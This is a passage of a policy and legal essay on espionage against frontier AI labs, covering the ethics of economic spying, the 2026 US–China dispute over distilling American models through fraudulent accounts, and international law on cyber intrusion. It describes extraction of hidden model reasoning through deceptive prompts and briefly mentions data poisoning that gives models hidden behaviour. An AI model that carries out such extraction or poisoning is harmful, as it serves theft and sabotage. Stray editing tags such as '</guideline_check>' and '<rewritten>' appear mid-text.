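Rivals may also want a frontier model so badly that its government calling it a national security asset hardly affects their decision to steal it. Lohn illustrated this with Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Only selected organisations could use Mythos when he testified in April 2026, and he told the commission that China would have to steal it to find out what it could do. He thought the labs were even more attractive targets because they had a backlog of thousands of newly discovered flaws, many of them still unfixed. An intelligence service could use such a list to break into foreign computers or to repair its own.

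Lohn's point about secrecy has become somewhat weaker since Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos 5 that outsiders can test. But a security service would be most interested in what the model could do without its safeguards, which the public version would not show. China also has a defensive reason to find out. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* cites reports that the NSA was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. A government whose networks are being attacked with a model has an obvious security reason to want a copy of it, even if the developer's own government calls the developer an ordinary software company.

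Feith makes a similar point about start-ups, which he says cross a "counterintelligence threshold" when their technology becomes strategically important, for example when a prototype starts working or a new material becomes essential for missiles. The US government has no systematic way of noticing this, and may learn of a company's importance only when the company wins a defence contract or suffers a break-in. China, however, is looking for such companies through investors, suppliers and recruiters. If Feith is right, foreign spies often recognise an important company before its own government does, so they can't be relying on the government's label.

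His historical example, the Manhattan Project, also supports this. American officials kept the project, which built the first atomic bombs, as secret as they could, and Soviet spies still penetrated it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the same reasoning to AI in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. He expected labs to face "the full force of foreign espionage" once it became clear that very advanced AI would decide military competition.

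The United States is interested in foreign labs for the same reason. Its 2025 AI Action Plan recommended monitoring "foreign frontier AI projects that may have national security implications", which a researcher at IAPS, an AI policy institute, welcomed. Agencies can do some of this by reading published papers and testing public models, so the plan does not prove that they break into Chinese labs. But if they do, they will want to argue that a rival's frontier lab is a legitimate target for security intelligence, even when it is privately owned. American officials would then find it hard to deny other states the same right to spy on American labs.

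Private ownership also does not seem to have troubled Hayden. The Washington Times (2016) reported that he called Russia's theft of emails from the Democratic Party, a private organisation, "honorable state espionage". He reasoned that a foreign intelligence service would naturally want to know what a major party in a rival country was saying, and this reasoning did not depend on anyone having declared the party a national security asset.

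If a rival would have stolen the model anyway, labeling it a national security asset did not cause the theft. But the label may still affect whether the victim's government can persuade others that the theft broke a rule.

### When spying on a company can be right

Hayden's idea of a legitimate target reflects what spies expect of one another, not whether spying on such targets is morally right. The philosopher Cécile Fabre has justified some economic espionage as a kind of self-defence. In one of her examples, a country losing a war to an unjust aggressor may steal secrets from companies that supply the aggressor's weapons and computer systems. She also allows peacetime spying on a company whose activities threaten a country's security or its people's basic well-being.

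Bellaby, in *The Ethics of Economic Espionage*, replies that she permits too much. He applies two requirements also found in the ethics of war, discrimination and proportionality. Discrimination requires spies to distinguish people who have made themselves liable to harm from people who have not. People can become liable by joining certain professions or by threatening others. Proportionality requires that the good the spying protects justify the harm it causes, including to innocent people.

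Bellaby is most willing to accept spying that keeps leaders informed. Fabre imagines a multinational company that maintains a country's nuclear reactors and appears to have close ties to a hostile government. If the country secretly checks how the company operates, it protects its people and does little harm beyond invading the company's privacy.

Commercial espionage is harder to justify because its harm spreads to people who did nothing to make themselves targets. When a foreign company uses stolen technology to undercut a competitor, the competitor's workers may lose their jobs, and suppliers and local shops then lose income. Bellaby argues that a thief cannot excuse this harm as a side effect, because the plan works only if the competitor loses business. Kao and Tadepalli found no net gain in Chinese exports, which would make such theft look even worse by his standard because it suggests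 there was little benefit to weigh against the harm.

On this view, a lab becomes a legitimate target through what it does. If its engineers help an intelligence agency break into another country's networks, that country has a reasonable case for spying on the lab to learn how to protect itself. If its country's president has only praised the lab in a speech, the lab hasn't threatened anybody, and the speech doesn't make its employees legitimate targets.

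Bellaby's distinction is hard to apply to model weights, because the same file can inform leaders and supply a competitor. An intelligence service might copy a model to learn whether it threatens the country's power stations, then pass the copy to a company a month later. The first use might be justified and the second not. A government that claims to have stolen a model in self-defence should therefore have to show that it keeps the copy away from the country's companies.

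Bellaby's standard is also stricter than the norm, so a theft can comply with the 2015 pledge and still be wrong under it. He cites American trade negotiators who had intelligence from the CIA and the NSA when they went into talks with Japan about cars. American officials defend such spying, but by his reasoning they would have to show that the benefit justified the harm to Japanese workers.

### One stolen model, four recipients

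A hypothetical case shows which judgements the label can change. A foreign intelligence service copies the weights of a private lab's newest model. The lab sells the model to offices and has no military contracts, but the model is good at finding software flaws. In one version, the lab's government has never singled out the model. In the other, which is otherwise identical, the president declared the model a national security asset a year before the theft.

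The table applies the purpose, recipient and target tests to four possible recipients, assuming that the service stole the model with that recipient in mind. The version of the target test used here forbids spying on private companies, except those that their own governments have declared security assets. "Allowed" means only that the test does not condemn the theft.

| Who gets the weights | Declared in advance? | Purpose test | Recipient test | Target test |
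|---|---|---|---|---|
| The intelligence service keeps them | No | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| The intelligence service keeps them | Yes | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| The military | No | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| The military | Yes | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| A commercial lab | No | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| A commercial lab | Yes | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
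| A lab that serves both | No | Disputed | Disputed | Forbidden |
| A lab that serves both | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | Allowed |

In all four cases, the declaration changes only the result of the target test. The 2015 pledge has no such test, so under its wording the declaration does not make a forbidden theft permissible.

Suppose the intelligence service keeps the weights and its analysts use the model to look for flaws in their own country's networks. No company benefits, so the victim could not have invoked the pledge even if its president had said nothing. The same is true if the service gives the weights to the army to help plan operations. The victim might object strongly to those operations, but not on the grounds of commercial espionage.

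When an intelligence service steals the weights and gives them to a commercial lab, the theft breaks the pledge with or without the declaration, because its purpose is to let a company at home sell a similar product without paying to develop it. Only the target test would excuse this. Governments that value the norm have good reason to reject that test, since it would permit foreign competitors to steal from any company a president praised.

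The declaration would not make the lab a legitimate target under a test based on ownership, because the lab would still be private, or under a test based on the lab's work, because it has no military contracts. The declaration matters only under a test that accepts the victim government's own description as final.

The hardest case, and perhaps the most realistic, is a lab that sells an AI assistant to the public and also writes software for the army. Defense One (2026) reported that former officials at the House hearing in July expected China to use stolen AI for both military and economic goals. Lohn likewise thought China had tactical reasons to steal AI, as well as a wish to help its industry and weaken American companies in world markets.

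Whether this theft breaks the pledge depends on how to treat mixed motives, which the pledge leaves open. If any commercial aim breaks the pledge, this theft does, and the declaration is no defence because it can only help show that the thief also had a security aim. If commercial advantage must be the main aim, the declaration could decide a close case in the thief's favour. If it must be the only aim, the thief needs to show just one genuine military use, and the recipient's work for the army would probably suffice even without the declaration.

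The first reading fits the wording best, because someone who intends two things intends each of them. American officials might hesitate to adopt it, since their own security spying sometimes benefits companies, as it could have done with Huawei. But a state can foresee that a theft will benefit its companies without stealing for that reason. One test of intent is whether the service did more for the lab than the army needed. It could have given the weights to military engineers, or let the lab use them only for army software. If it let the lab put them into a public product, it probably intended the lab to profit.

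Investigators would then need evidence about the recipient. Williams cites research showing that the founder or controller of 95 of China's top 100 private companies was, or had been, a member of a party or state body. Such ties make it hard to separate companies from the state, but they do not show that a company works for the army. The Cairo Review found no evidence that Chinese AI labs were deeply involved in China's military industry. If there is still no such evidence when a Chinese lab receives stolen weights, China will have trouble presenting the delivery as military work. American officials who insist that every Chinese lab serves the army would make that defence easier.

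The recipient can also change after the theft. If the service steals the weights for its own analysts and gives them to a company two years later, the original theft may have complied with the pledge. The handover would be a separate decision with a commercial aim, and the victim could reasonably argue that it violates the spirit of the pledge, if not its wording. By then, though, the model might be too outdated to help the company much.

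### Words compared with contracts and capability

A lab's military and intelligence work gives a rival a better argument for targeting it than the label "national security asset" does, because the work changes the lab's role. The Cairo Review reports that Anthropic has placed engineers inside the NSA to help with cyber operations against China. It says Chinese analysts already treat this work and the Pentagon's dispute with the company over military uses of its models as proof that Washington puts security needs ahead of private companies' values. The NSA's December statement could serve the same purpose. Lotz reported that the agency said its collaboration with the labs was "advancing research that improves national security". Because this describes joint security work, a Chinese diplomat could use it more effectively than general praise.

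A military contract only makes it easier for a thief to claim a security motive, though, as with the military suppliers in the 2014 indictment. If a lab kept its military models, staff and computers separate from its commercial ones, a thief who took only the commercial model would find that motive harder to claim.

Government restrictions can also reveal that officials regard a model as strategic. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. The restriction was temporary, but other governments could see that Washington was prepared to interrupt a company's business on security grounds. After such an order, avoiding the phrase "national security asset" would do little to hide how officials regard the models.

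A model's capability gives a rival the strongest reason to spy and is the hardest factor for a lab to avoid. A lab can refuse military work, and a president can choose different words, but a model that finds serious flaws in widely used software will interest every intelligence service that learns of it. If the government praised only one of two labs with equally capable models, a competent service would still want both models. If the praised lab's model were mediocre and the other lab's were exceptional, the service would probably pursue the exceptional one.

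A lab's capabilities and contracts already weaken its government's complaint about theft, so calling the lab a national security asset does relatively little further damage. The damage is greatest when the thief's motives are mixed, the evidence is thin and allies are undecided, because a quotation from the victim's own president may then sway them. The government can limit the damage by keeping the label out of its complaint and presenting evidence that the thief meant a company to profit. Without such evidence, the norm would not have helped much even if nobody had used the label.

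## The distillation dispute of 2026 as a test case

In 2026 the United States accused several Chinese AI companies of distilling American frontier models, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. Officials called this both theft from private firms and a threat to national security, so the dispute shows how a government fares when it makes both claims. It only partly tests the argument about legitimate targets, because the accused are companies and not an intelligence service.

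### How a company complaint became a government one

The labs complained first. Defense One (2026) reports that in February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The same month, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek was still trying to distill OpenAI's models.

On 23 April Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, took up the complaint on the government's behalf. In a memorandum quoted in Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), he accused foreign entities, mostly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill U.S. frontier AI systems". He named no companies. Kratsios promised to share information with American developers, help them coordinate their defences and consider ways to hold the foreign actors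 accountable.

He gave both commercial and security reasons. He wrote that the copies did not match the originals but let foreign firms sell similar models for less. They also let those firms "deliberately strip security protocols from the resulting models", according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

The next day the State Department reportedly sent a cable telling its diplomats to warn foreign governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. It also sent Beijing a formal message. But Washington was slower to punish anyone. In June, Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that American firms need a licence to supply. The administration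 held off on the listing to avoid friction with Beijing.

In July the White House made the more specific charge that Moonshot had covertly distilled Anthropic's Fable to build a new model, Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" when distillation crossed the line into theft (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*). OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had drawn on OpenAI's.

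text's absence of one, so none needs correcting.
</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
The most detailed official account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI issued on 8 September. It added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies that Anthropic had named. The agencies accused all six of extracting "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers and sent requests through resellers that hid where they came from. The agencies wrote that this violated the American companies' terms of use. They also wrote that the campaigns were conducted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker charge than saying that Beijing ordered or paid for them.

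### What the evidence supports

Anthropic's own figures have grown since February. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), from the Washington think tank SCSP, combines Anthropic's February and June disclosures into a total of at least 44.8 million exchanges through about 49,000 accounts. More than 28 million of these exchanges came from operators that Anthropic linked to Alibaba, between 22 April and 5 June. If that is right, the largest known campaign ran during the six weeks after the White House memorandum, which evidently did not deter the operators.

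SCSP warns that these are a company's allegations about its competitors, but it is fairly clear that the copying happened. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters story, drew on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output to train Chinese ones.

How much distillation helped is harder to say. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from CNAS, another Washington think tank, cites an estimate that the 16 million exchanges reported in February contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. It divides these among the three companies and finds that the shares exceed "by orders of magnitude" the 6.4 billion tokens that DeepSeek probably used in one stage of training its R1 model. That overstates the case, because an equal third would be about eight to 21 times as large,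 and the shares were very unequal. DeepSeek had only about 150,000 of the exchanges, or less than four billion tokens at the same number of tokens per exchange. It may have taken more without being caught, or from other American labs.

The dates in the agencies' account of DeepSeek are also inconsistent. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, about seven months after R1. They may have meant later versions of R1 and V3.

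The timing of Chinese progress does not closely match the campaigns either. On an index that combines many AI benchmarks, SCSP puts the American lead at roughly 26 points in September 2023, three in January 2025 and nine in November 2025. Most of the narrowing therefore came before or around the time the campaigns are known to have begun, and the gap then widened while they continued. But the Chinese companies might have fallen further behind without distillation. In late November, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Z.AI had missed the planned release of its next flagship model, partly because American labs had become better at blocking distillation. The report relied on one anonymous source for this, but it suggests that at least one company had depended on answers from American models.

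The uncertainty matters more for the security complaint than for the commercial one. A company can object to fraudulent accounts even if the fraud gained little, but a national security complaint requires a substantial threat. Bessent did not help the security complaint when he said, on the day the advisory came out, that the Chinese "can never get ahead of us" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*).

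### Which words of the 2015 pledge fit

The dispute resembles a commercial one in most respects. Companies did the copying to make better products at lower cost, and they gained access through services that the American labs sell. However, the pledge Obama and Xi made in 2015 only partly fits the complaint.

| Words of the pledge | What the United States alleges | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| "conduct or knowingly support" | Companies did the copying and the government probably knew | Poor |
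| "cyber-enabled" | The companies sent requests over the internet | Good |
| "theft" | They used paid services, often under false identities and against the terms of use | Disputed |
| "intellectual property", including trade secrets | They took answers that the labs sell, and sometimes reasoning that the labs hide | Disputed |
| "the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies" | They wanted to develop models faster and more cheaply | Good |

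Commercial purpose, usually the hardest part to prove, is the easiest here. A company that sells AI models has an obvious motive to improve them, which can be inferred without a leaked order.

The complaint is weakest on the role of the state. Even the looser G20 version of the norm requires a state to support the theft, and knowing about it is not support. CNAS offers two hints of a larger state role, but neither shows that an official helped. The three campaigns in Anthropic's first disclosure followed a similar pattern, which might mean somebody coordinated them, but companies that buy from the same resellers would also behave alike. Some of the resellers' traffic runs over the networks of state-linked telephone companies, though telephone companies carry everyone's traffic.

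China's own internet controls may give Washington a better argument. Lohn told the congressional commission in April that American labs keep their services out of China and that China's Great Firewall also blocks them. Beijing has already chosen to restrict access to these models. If it lets a few favoured companies bypass the block, that would be closer to support than mere awareness is, but Washington would have to show that the exception was deliberate.

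It is also doubtful that distillation counts as theft. Lohn was unsure whether three American laws cover it: the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (which deals with hacking), the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, and the law on economic espionage. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) describes the hacking law as perhaps the most direct fit, because the companies used fraudulent credentials, and says it is an open legal question whether a model's outputs can be trade secrets. CNAS adds that the false accounts may amount to wire fraud.

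All of these theories except the one about trade secrets concern how the companies got access, not what they learned. A Chinese company that bought the same answers under its own name might have breached only a contract. The trade secrets argument is stronger for the step-by-step reasoning that many American developers hide from customers, since a company that uses deceptive prompts to extract it takes something the developer never offered for sale. Still, American diplomats will struggle to accuse Beijing of supporting theft until American courts have ruled that this conduct is theft.

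### What each complaint would let Washington demand

These difficulties help explain why advocates of a tougher response turn to national security. The March article in Just Security says the case for government action depends on keeping the models' capabilities away from the Chinese army and intelligence services, not on "any claim of commercial innocence" by American labs.

Basing the case on security avoids an awkward comparison. American labs trained their own models on text from the internet, often without permission, and Elon Musk called Anthropic "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". Just Security replies that the Chinese companies used thousands of fake accounts and that copyright owners can sue American labs in American courts. Both points are reasonable, but they lead to a long argument about who copied from whom. The security interest would remain even if the American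 labs lost that argument.

It also requires less proof. Officials can put a company on the Entity List if specific facts give them "reasonable cause to believe" that its activities endanger American security or foreign policy. They don't have to show that a model's answers are trade secrets or that Beijing was involved. With an emergency order, which Just Security and CNAS recommend, the president could also bar American companies from serving the Chinese labs and eventually freeze the labs' assets.

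But the security complaint mostly justifies action by the United States alone. It gives the United States little to demand of China, which has never promised to keep foreign technology away from its army. Under the commercial complaint, the United States could ask China to honour its promise by investigating the six companies, ending any official help and enforcing its own block. Britain and Australia, which have similar promises from China, could ask for the same without taking sides in a contest over military power.

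If the Chinese companies stopped using false accounts, or bought a licence to train on American models' answers, that would settle the commercial complaint but not the security one, because a model trained with permission would be just as useful to an army.

Some of the proposed penalties would weaken the complaint of commercial espionage. Just Security proposes that the government designate the Chinese labs as military companies, or as part of the defence sector, partly to undermine their claim to be "purely commercial actors". But Washington can invoke the 2015 pledge only if the labs copied for commercial reasons. Officials can reconcile the two claims if they are careful. DeepSeek may have copied to improve its products, and the Chinese army may have bought those products later, as dozens of procurement contracts suggest. Later military use would not excuse a theft that had a commercial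 purpose.

The Entity List may also be ineffective against distillation. The Commerce Department listed Zhipu AI, now called Z.AI, in January 2025 for helping to modernise the Chinese military. According to the NSA, CISA and the FBI, the company had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. CNAS explains that the department does not treat cloud services or queries to a model as items the list controls.

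### The Chinese replies

Chinese officials denied the accusations and objected to the motive behind them. The state-owned China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026) reports that on 27 July the Ministry of Commerce called the American approach "AI hegemony" and a double standard with no factual or legal basis, and threatened countermeasures. After the September advisory, the Foreign Ministry's Mao Ning told Washington to stop "smearing China" and credited Chinese progress to self-reliance and open cooperation, according to the same newspaper's *China slams US allegations on AI distillation* (2026).

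The Ministry of Commerce also pointed out that Chinese models had come out at about the same time as leading American ones. This argument has some force, because nobody can distill a model before it is available, but developers can learn from earlier models and react quickly to new ones. MiniMax reportedly moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

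The ministry added that many American companies distill Chinese models. That may be true, but Chinese labs publish many of their models for others to use, and SCSP treats authorization as the key distinction. The double standard is easier to see in CNAS's definition, under which unauthorized copying is "adversarial" only if it serves a foreign adversary or a company under its jurisdiction. A French start-up that copied a model through 20,000 fake accounts would fall outside that definition. Allies will find it easier to support a rule against fraudulent access that applies to everyone.

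Xiao, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, gave a fuller reply in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* on the day Kratsios issued his memorandum. Xiao considers the legal status of distillation ambiguous and notes that American firms have used similar methods among themselves. The essay argues that Washington has turned a technical matter into one of national security, and that this "excessive securitisation" could split the world into rival technology blocs and leave developing countries dependent on a few firms.

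Xiao also writes that American labs now serve partly "as instruments of strategic policy", but uses this to argue that the labs and their government are shutting out competitors, not that the labs are fair targets for spies. The two ministries did not claim a right to take the models either. To call distillation security espionage, China would have to admit that the state was behind it, and that would contradict its whole defence, which is that Chinese companies succeeded by their own work.

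### Condemning the copying while defending open models

The administration had to make its accusation without condemning open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Moonshot, DeepSeek and other accused companies publish such models, and American businesses use them because they are cheap. The Chinese Commerce Ministry noted that nearly 200 American start-ups had urged Washington not to cut off access. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer some of the accused companies' models on their cloud services, according to CNAS.

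Kratsios therefore separated two kinds of distillation. In July he wrote that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role in this open innovation ecosystem", but that "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" to steal American technology was unacceptable. In April he had said there was "nothing open about supposedly open models" that came from malicious copying. On this view, a developer that gets its training data through deception does wrong even if it publishes the finished model.

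This is a sensible rule for developers, but it does not cover their customers. If Kimi K3 contains stolen property, an American start-up that builds a product on it is also using stolen property. The administration has threatened the Chinese companies and tried to leave the American users alone, which would become harder if it froze the companies' assets. The second Just Security article warns that such sanctions would raise "hard questions" for American firms that have built products on Chinese models.

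The rule is also basically commercial. It concerns permission and honesty, and an American company could break it. The security concern applies however a model was trained, since the Chinese army can use any openly published model. The complaint about missing safeguards would also apply to many open-weight models developed without copying. The danger from Kimi K3 may be modest, because British and American government testers found in July, according to Axios, that its cyber abilities were significantly below those of other frontier models.

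### What the two framings have achieved

By mid-October, Washington had put none of the companies on the Entity List over distillation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved unanimously in April, would give the government 180 days to identify the companies responsible and would allow, but not require, sanctions. Lohn doubted that the bill was strong enough to deter theft. But it would require officials to document any material help from foreign governments, which is the evidence that a complaint under the 2015 pledge lacks. A narrower bill from October would have a federal standards agency write guidance on defending against distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

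Talks with China have not settled the matter. When Xi visited Washington in late September, he and Trump agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents but made no major breakthrough, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) lists technology competition among the issues they left unresolved. Xi again promoted cooperation on AI before his November meeting with Trump, as Stan reported in *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (2026).

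The measures that seem to have slowed the Chinese companies did not depend on the accusation. American labs tightened their defences, which their terms of use allowed. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for Chinese companies to use large amounts of advanced American computing power in overseas data centres. The rule has a security rationale and applies whether or not a company has distilled anything. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to that computing power entirely, according to The Business Times.

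So far, treating frontier AI as a national security asset while keeping the norm against commercial espionage has not done the harm that the argument about legitimate targets predicts. China has not defended distillation as ordinary spying, and it could hardly do so while denying any part in it. A theft of weights by its intelligence service would be different, because the main accusation would then concern the state's role, and a security motive would be the obvious excuse.

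The complaint has become less credible because the same officials talk about stolen property, military danger and American leadership, which lets Beijing tell other governments that the real aim is to hold China back. The delay in listing DeepSeek also suggests that the threat was not urgent enough to disrupt trade diplomacy. China has little reason to make concessions if it cannot tell what would end the dispute. Just Security recommends easing the pressure if the labs verifiably stop their campaigns and dismantle the networks of fake accounts. Those are good terms for settling a complaint about fraud, but they would leave the Chinese army free to use every model the labs had already trained.

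## Whether international law protects what states now call strategic

The 2015 promises are political commitments, and they cover only theft meant to help companies compete. If a foreign intelligence service stole a lab's model weights, the lab's government might therefore look for a legal rule that applies whatever the thief's purpose. Such a rule would not excuse theft for security reasons, so it would not matter whether the government had called the lab a national security asset.

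The American reaction to the theft of the personnel files shows what states tolerate, which can differ from what the law permits. A state may put up with an unlawful act because objecting would be too damaging, or expel diplomats over an act that was unfriendly but lawful. Long toleration can still affect the law, because customary international law consists of what states generally do and accept as law. Lawyers can therefore cite decades of tolerated spying as evidence that no rule forbids it.

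### The traditional view

*Economic Cyber Espionage and International Law* (Fidler, 2013) says that a victim could always claim that spying violated its sovereignty, but that states had accepted so much spying that the claim was not serious. The laws of war and diplomacy do not prohibit spying either. Ney (2020), then the Pentagon's chief lawyer, took the same view in *Some Considerations for Conducting Legal Reviews of U.S. Military Cyber Operations*. He observed that no treaty prohibited espionage and that many states practised it, and concluded that international law does not prohibit espionage "per se", even when spies enter foreign territory or networks.

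The words "per se" leave room for some espionage to be unlawful. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, an influential but non-binding guide to international law in cyberspace, also says that customary international law does not forbid espionage as such. According to interface's *Cyber Red Flags*, the manual adds that an operation becomes unlawful if some aspect of it breaks another rule. For example, an agency that crashes a hospital's computers while copying its files cannot excuse the damage by calling it espionage.

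Trade law looks more promising because TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, requires members to protect companies' trade secrets. But Fidler points out that members generally owe this duty only inside their own territory. If Chinese officials took secrets from an American firm's office in Shanghai, China might be in breach, but the agreement does not seem to cover a remote theft from a server in California. A country bringing a complaint would also have to prove that another government was responsible, perhaps by revealing how its own spies knew. When Fidler wrote, no member had shown any interest in pursuing such a case.

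A victim could instead impose trade sanctions and defend them under the organization's national security exceptions. Calling frontier AI a national security asset might then help the victim rather than the thief, although Fidler thought it was unsettled whether other members could challenge the use of those exceptions.

### Kurosaki's paradox

Kurosaki argues that the traditional view increasingly disadvantages the countries that rely on it. If sovereignty is a rule that forbids breaking into another state's networks, it protects a state's own networks but also restricts its spies. Several states with strong intelligence agencies have therefore rejected the rule, avoided committing themselves to it, or limited it to break-ins that do damage.

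A state that considers intrusions lawful when they do no damage has no clear legal ground for objecting when it is the victim of one. This applies to the copying of model weights, which breaks nothing and leaves the lab's systems working normally.

This gap matters more now that governments have declared AI infrastructure strategic. Britain's plan for AI describes computing infrastructure as "critical strategic assets". The 24 signatories of Pax Silica, which the United States launched in December 2025, have committed to protecting sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control". None of this gives governments a legal remedy if a foreign state copies the technology. Kurosaki says that Washington's legal position conflicts with its policy and that it can no longer put off choosing between them, but he does not tell it to adopt the strict rule.

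He also discusses data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts training data so that a model learns hidden behaviour. This is a less clear example of the gap than copying weights, which leaves nothing damaged. As he acknowledges, a poisoned model is arguably damaged already, even if proving it takes years.

### Which states would call the copying unlawful

States agree that sovereignty applies to computer networks but disagree about what it forbids. *Unpacking Open Ended Working Group on ICT Security International law* (2026), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, traces the agreement to a UN expert group of 2012–2013.

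The African Union takes the strictest view. Its January 2024 position, published by the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre CCDCOE as *Common position of the African Union (2024)*, treats "any unauthorized access by a State" to computer infrastructure in another state as unlawful, with no minimum level of harm. The African Union argues that a threshold would favour powerful states, which have the means to operate below it. On this view, a foreign service breaks the law as soon as it enters the lab's network, before it copies anything.

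France reaches nearly the same result. CCDCOE's *National position of France (2019)* states that any "cyberattack against French digital systems" by a state breaches French sovereignty. Kenny (2021), in *France, Cyber Operations and Sovereignty*, notes that the French definition of a cyberattack includes deliberate harm to the confidentiality of data, which copying weights would involve. Visek (2024), a senior State Department lawyer, says in the lecture *International Law and Cyberspace* that a later French military manual may take a more nuanced view.

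Kurosaki also cites Austria's 2024 paper, which he reads as extending the rule to industrial espionage against a chip manufacturer, but Austria's position is less clear. In the example quoted in CCDCOE's *National position of Austria (2024)*, a foreign ministry discovers spies in its system and has to shut the whole system down. The shutdown may be what makes the spying a breach. An analysis in Just Security found it unclear whether Austria would object to an intrusion that caused no damage or loss of function. A lab that found intruders would probably have to take part of its network offline, so Austria's reasoning might cover most discovered thefts, though it would be odd if the legality of a theft depended on how the victim responded.

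Most Western states look for harmful effects when deciding whether a cyber operation violates sovereignty. In Kurosaki's summary of the Tallinn Manual's approach, an operation does so if it causes physical damage or loss of function, or interferes with inherently governmental work. Visek quotes Canada, which considers the "scope, scale, impact or severity of disruption", and New Zealand, which denies that sovereignty forbids every unauthorised intrusion. Silently copying a model's weights disrupts nothing, and selling an AI model is not governmental work, so these states would probably have to call the theft lawful.

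Britain does not accept a separate rule of sovereignty in cyberspace. The UK Government's *Application of international law to states' conduct in cyberspace* (2021) relies on the rule of non-intervention, which forbids a state to coerce another over matters that the other may decide freely. In *International Law in Future Frontiers*, a 2022 speech, Braverman, then Attorney General, read coercion broadly enough to include shutting down hospital computers or disrupting tax collection, but she distinguished it from "routine and legitimate information-gathering". Stealing a lab's weights does not deprive the British government of control over any decision, so it would be hard to call the theft coercive.

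Kurosaki groups the United States with Britain, but American officials have been less definite. Ney said the Pentagon's view "shares similarities" with the British one. Visek described Britain as the only state to reject a rule of sovereignty and said the United States "continues to study" when a cyber operation violates sovereignty. Washington could therefore still accept the rule without contradicting itself. It has less freedom to change its position on espionage, because Ney's statement covers virtual intrusions, which would include copying weights.

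### What illegality would add

A government can always respond with retorsion, meaning unfriendly but lawful acts such as expelling diplomats or imposing many kinds of sanctions. If the theft broke international law, the government can also take countermeasures, which are acts that would normally break an obligation to the other state, such as suspending landing rights that a treaty guarantees to its airlines. Britain's statement limits countermeasures to necessary and proportionate steps, without force, that press the other state to comply with the law.

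Compliance is a difficult goal after weights have been stolen, because nobody can verify that the thief has deleted every copy. The victim could still demand compensation or an end to further break-ins. Britain has argued that a series of short intrusions may together amount to one wrongful act, which would help against an intelligence service that breaks in repeatedly.

For the United States, the missing remedy matters less than Kurosaki suggests. A state needs to justify a response as a countermeasure only if the response would otherwise be illegal. Ney's department did not believe that customary international law generally forbids operations in foreign networks that stop short of force or coercion. On that view, American hackers could probably break into the thief's servers and delete a copy of the weights without showing that the theft was unlawful, though French hackers would have to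 show this, at least under France's own rule. Ney also thought countermeasures were often unavailable in practice, because officials could not establish in time that an act was unlawful and that a state was behind it. Washington's position limits it more when it wants to respond outside cyberspace, for example by suspending a treaty obligation.

Kurosaki is also concerned about support from allies. Each country imposes sanctions under its own laws, and he argues that these parallel measures do not amount to a joint finding that the thief broke international law. A joint finding would be most useful when the theft had a security purpose, because the 2015 commitments would not apply.

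It might not lead to much joint action, however, because the governments with the strictest rule against intrusion have promised little help in enforcing it. France says collective countermeasures are "not authorised", so it could not take them on behalf of an American lab. The African Union reserved its position on whether countermeasures are legal in cyberspace. Braverman said only that states could consider how the law might allow for a collective response.

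The rule also protects infrastructure based on its location. If an American lab kept a copy of its weights in a Gulf data centre, a foreign service that stole it would have entered the host country's territory. Visek lists as an open question how storing a state's data on a server in a third country affects that state's sovereignty. The United States might have to rely on the host to complain.

### Is custom moving towards the strict rule?

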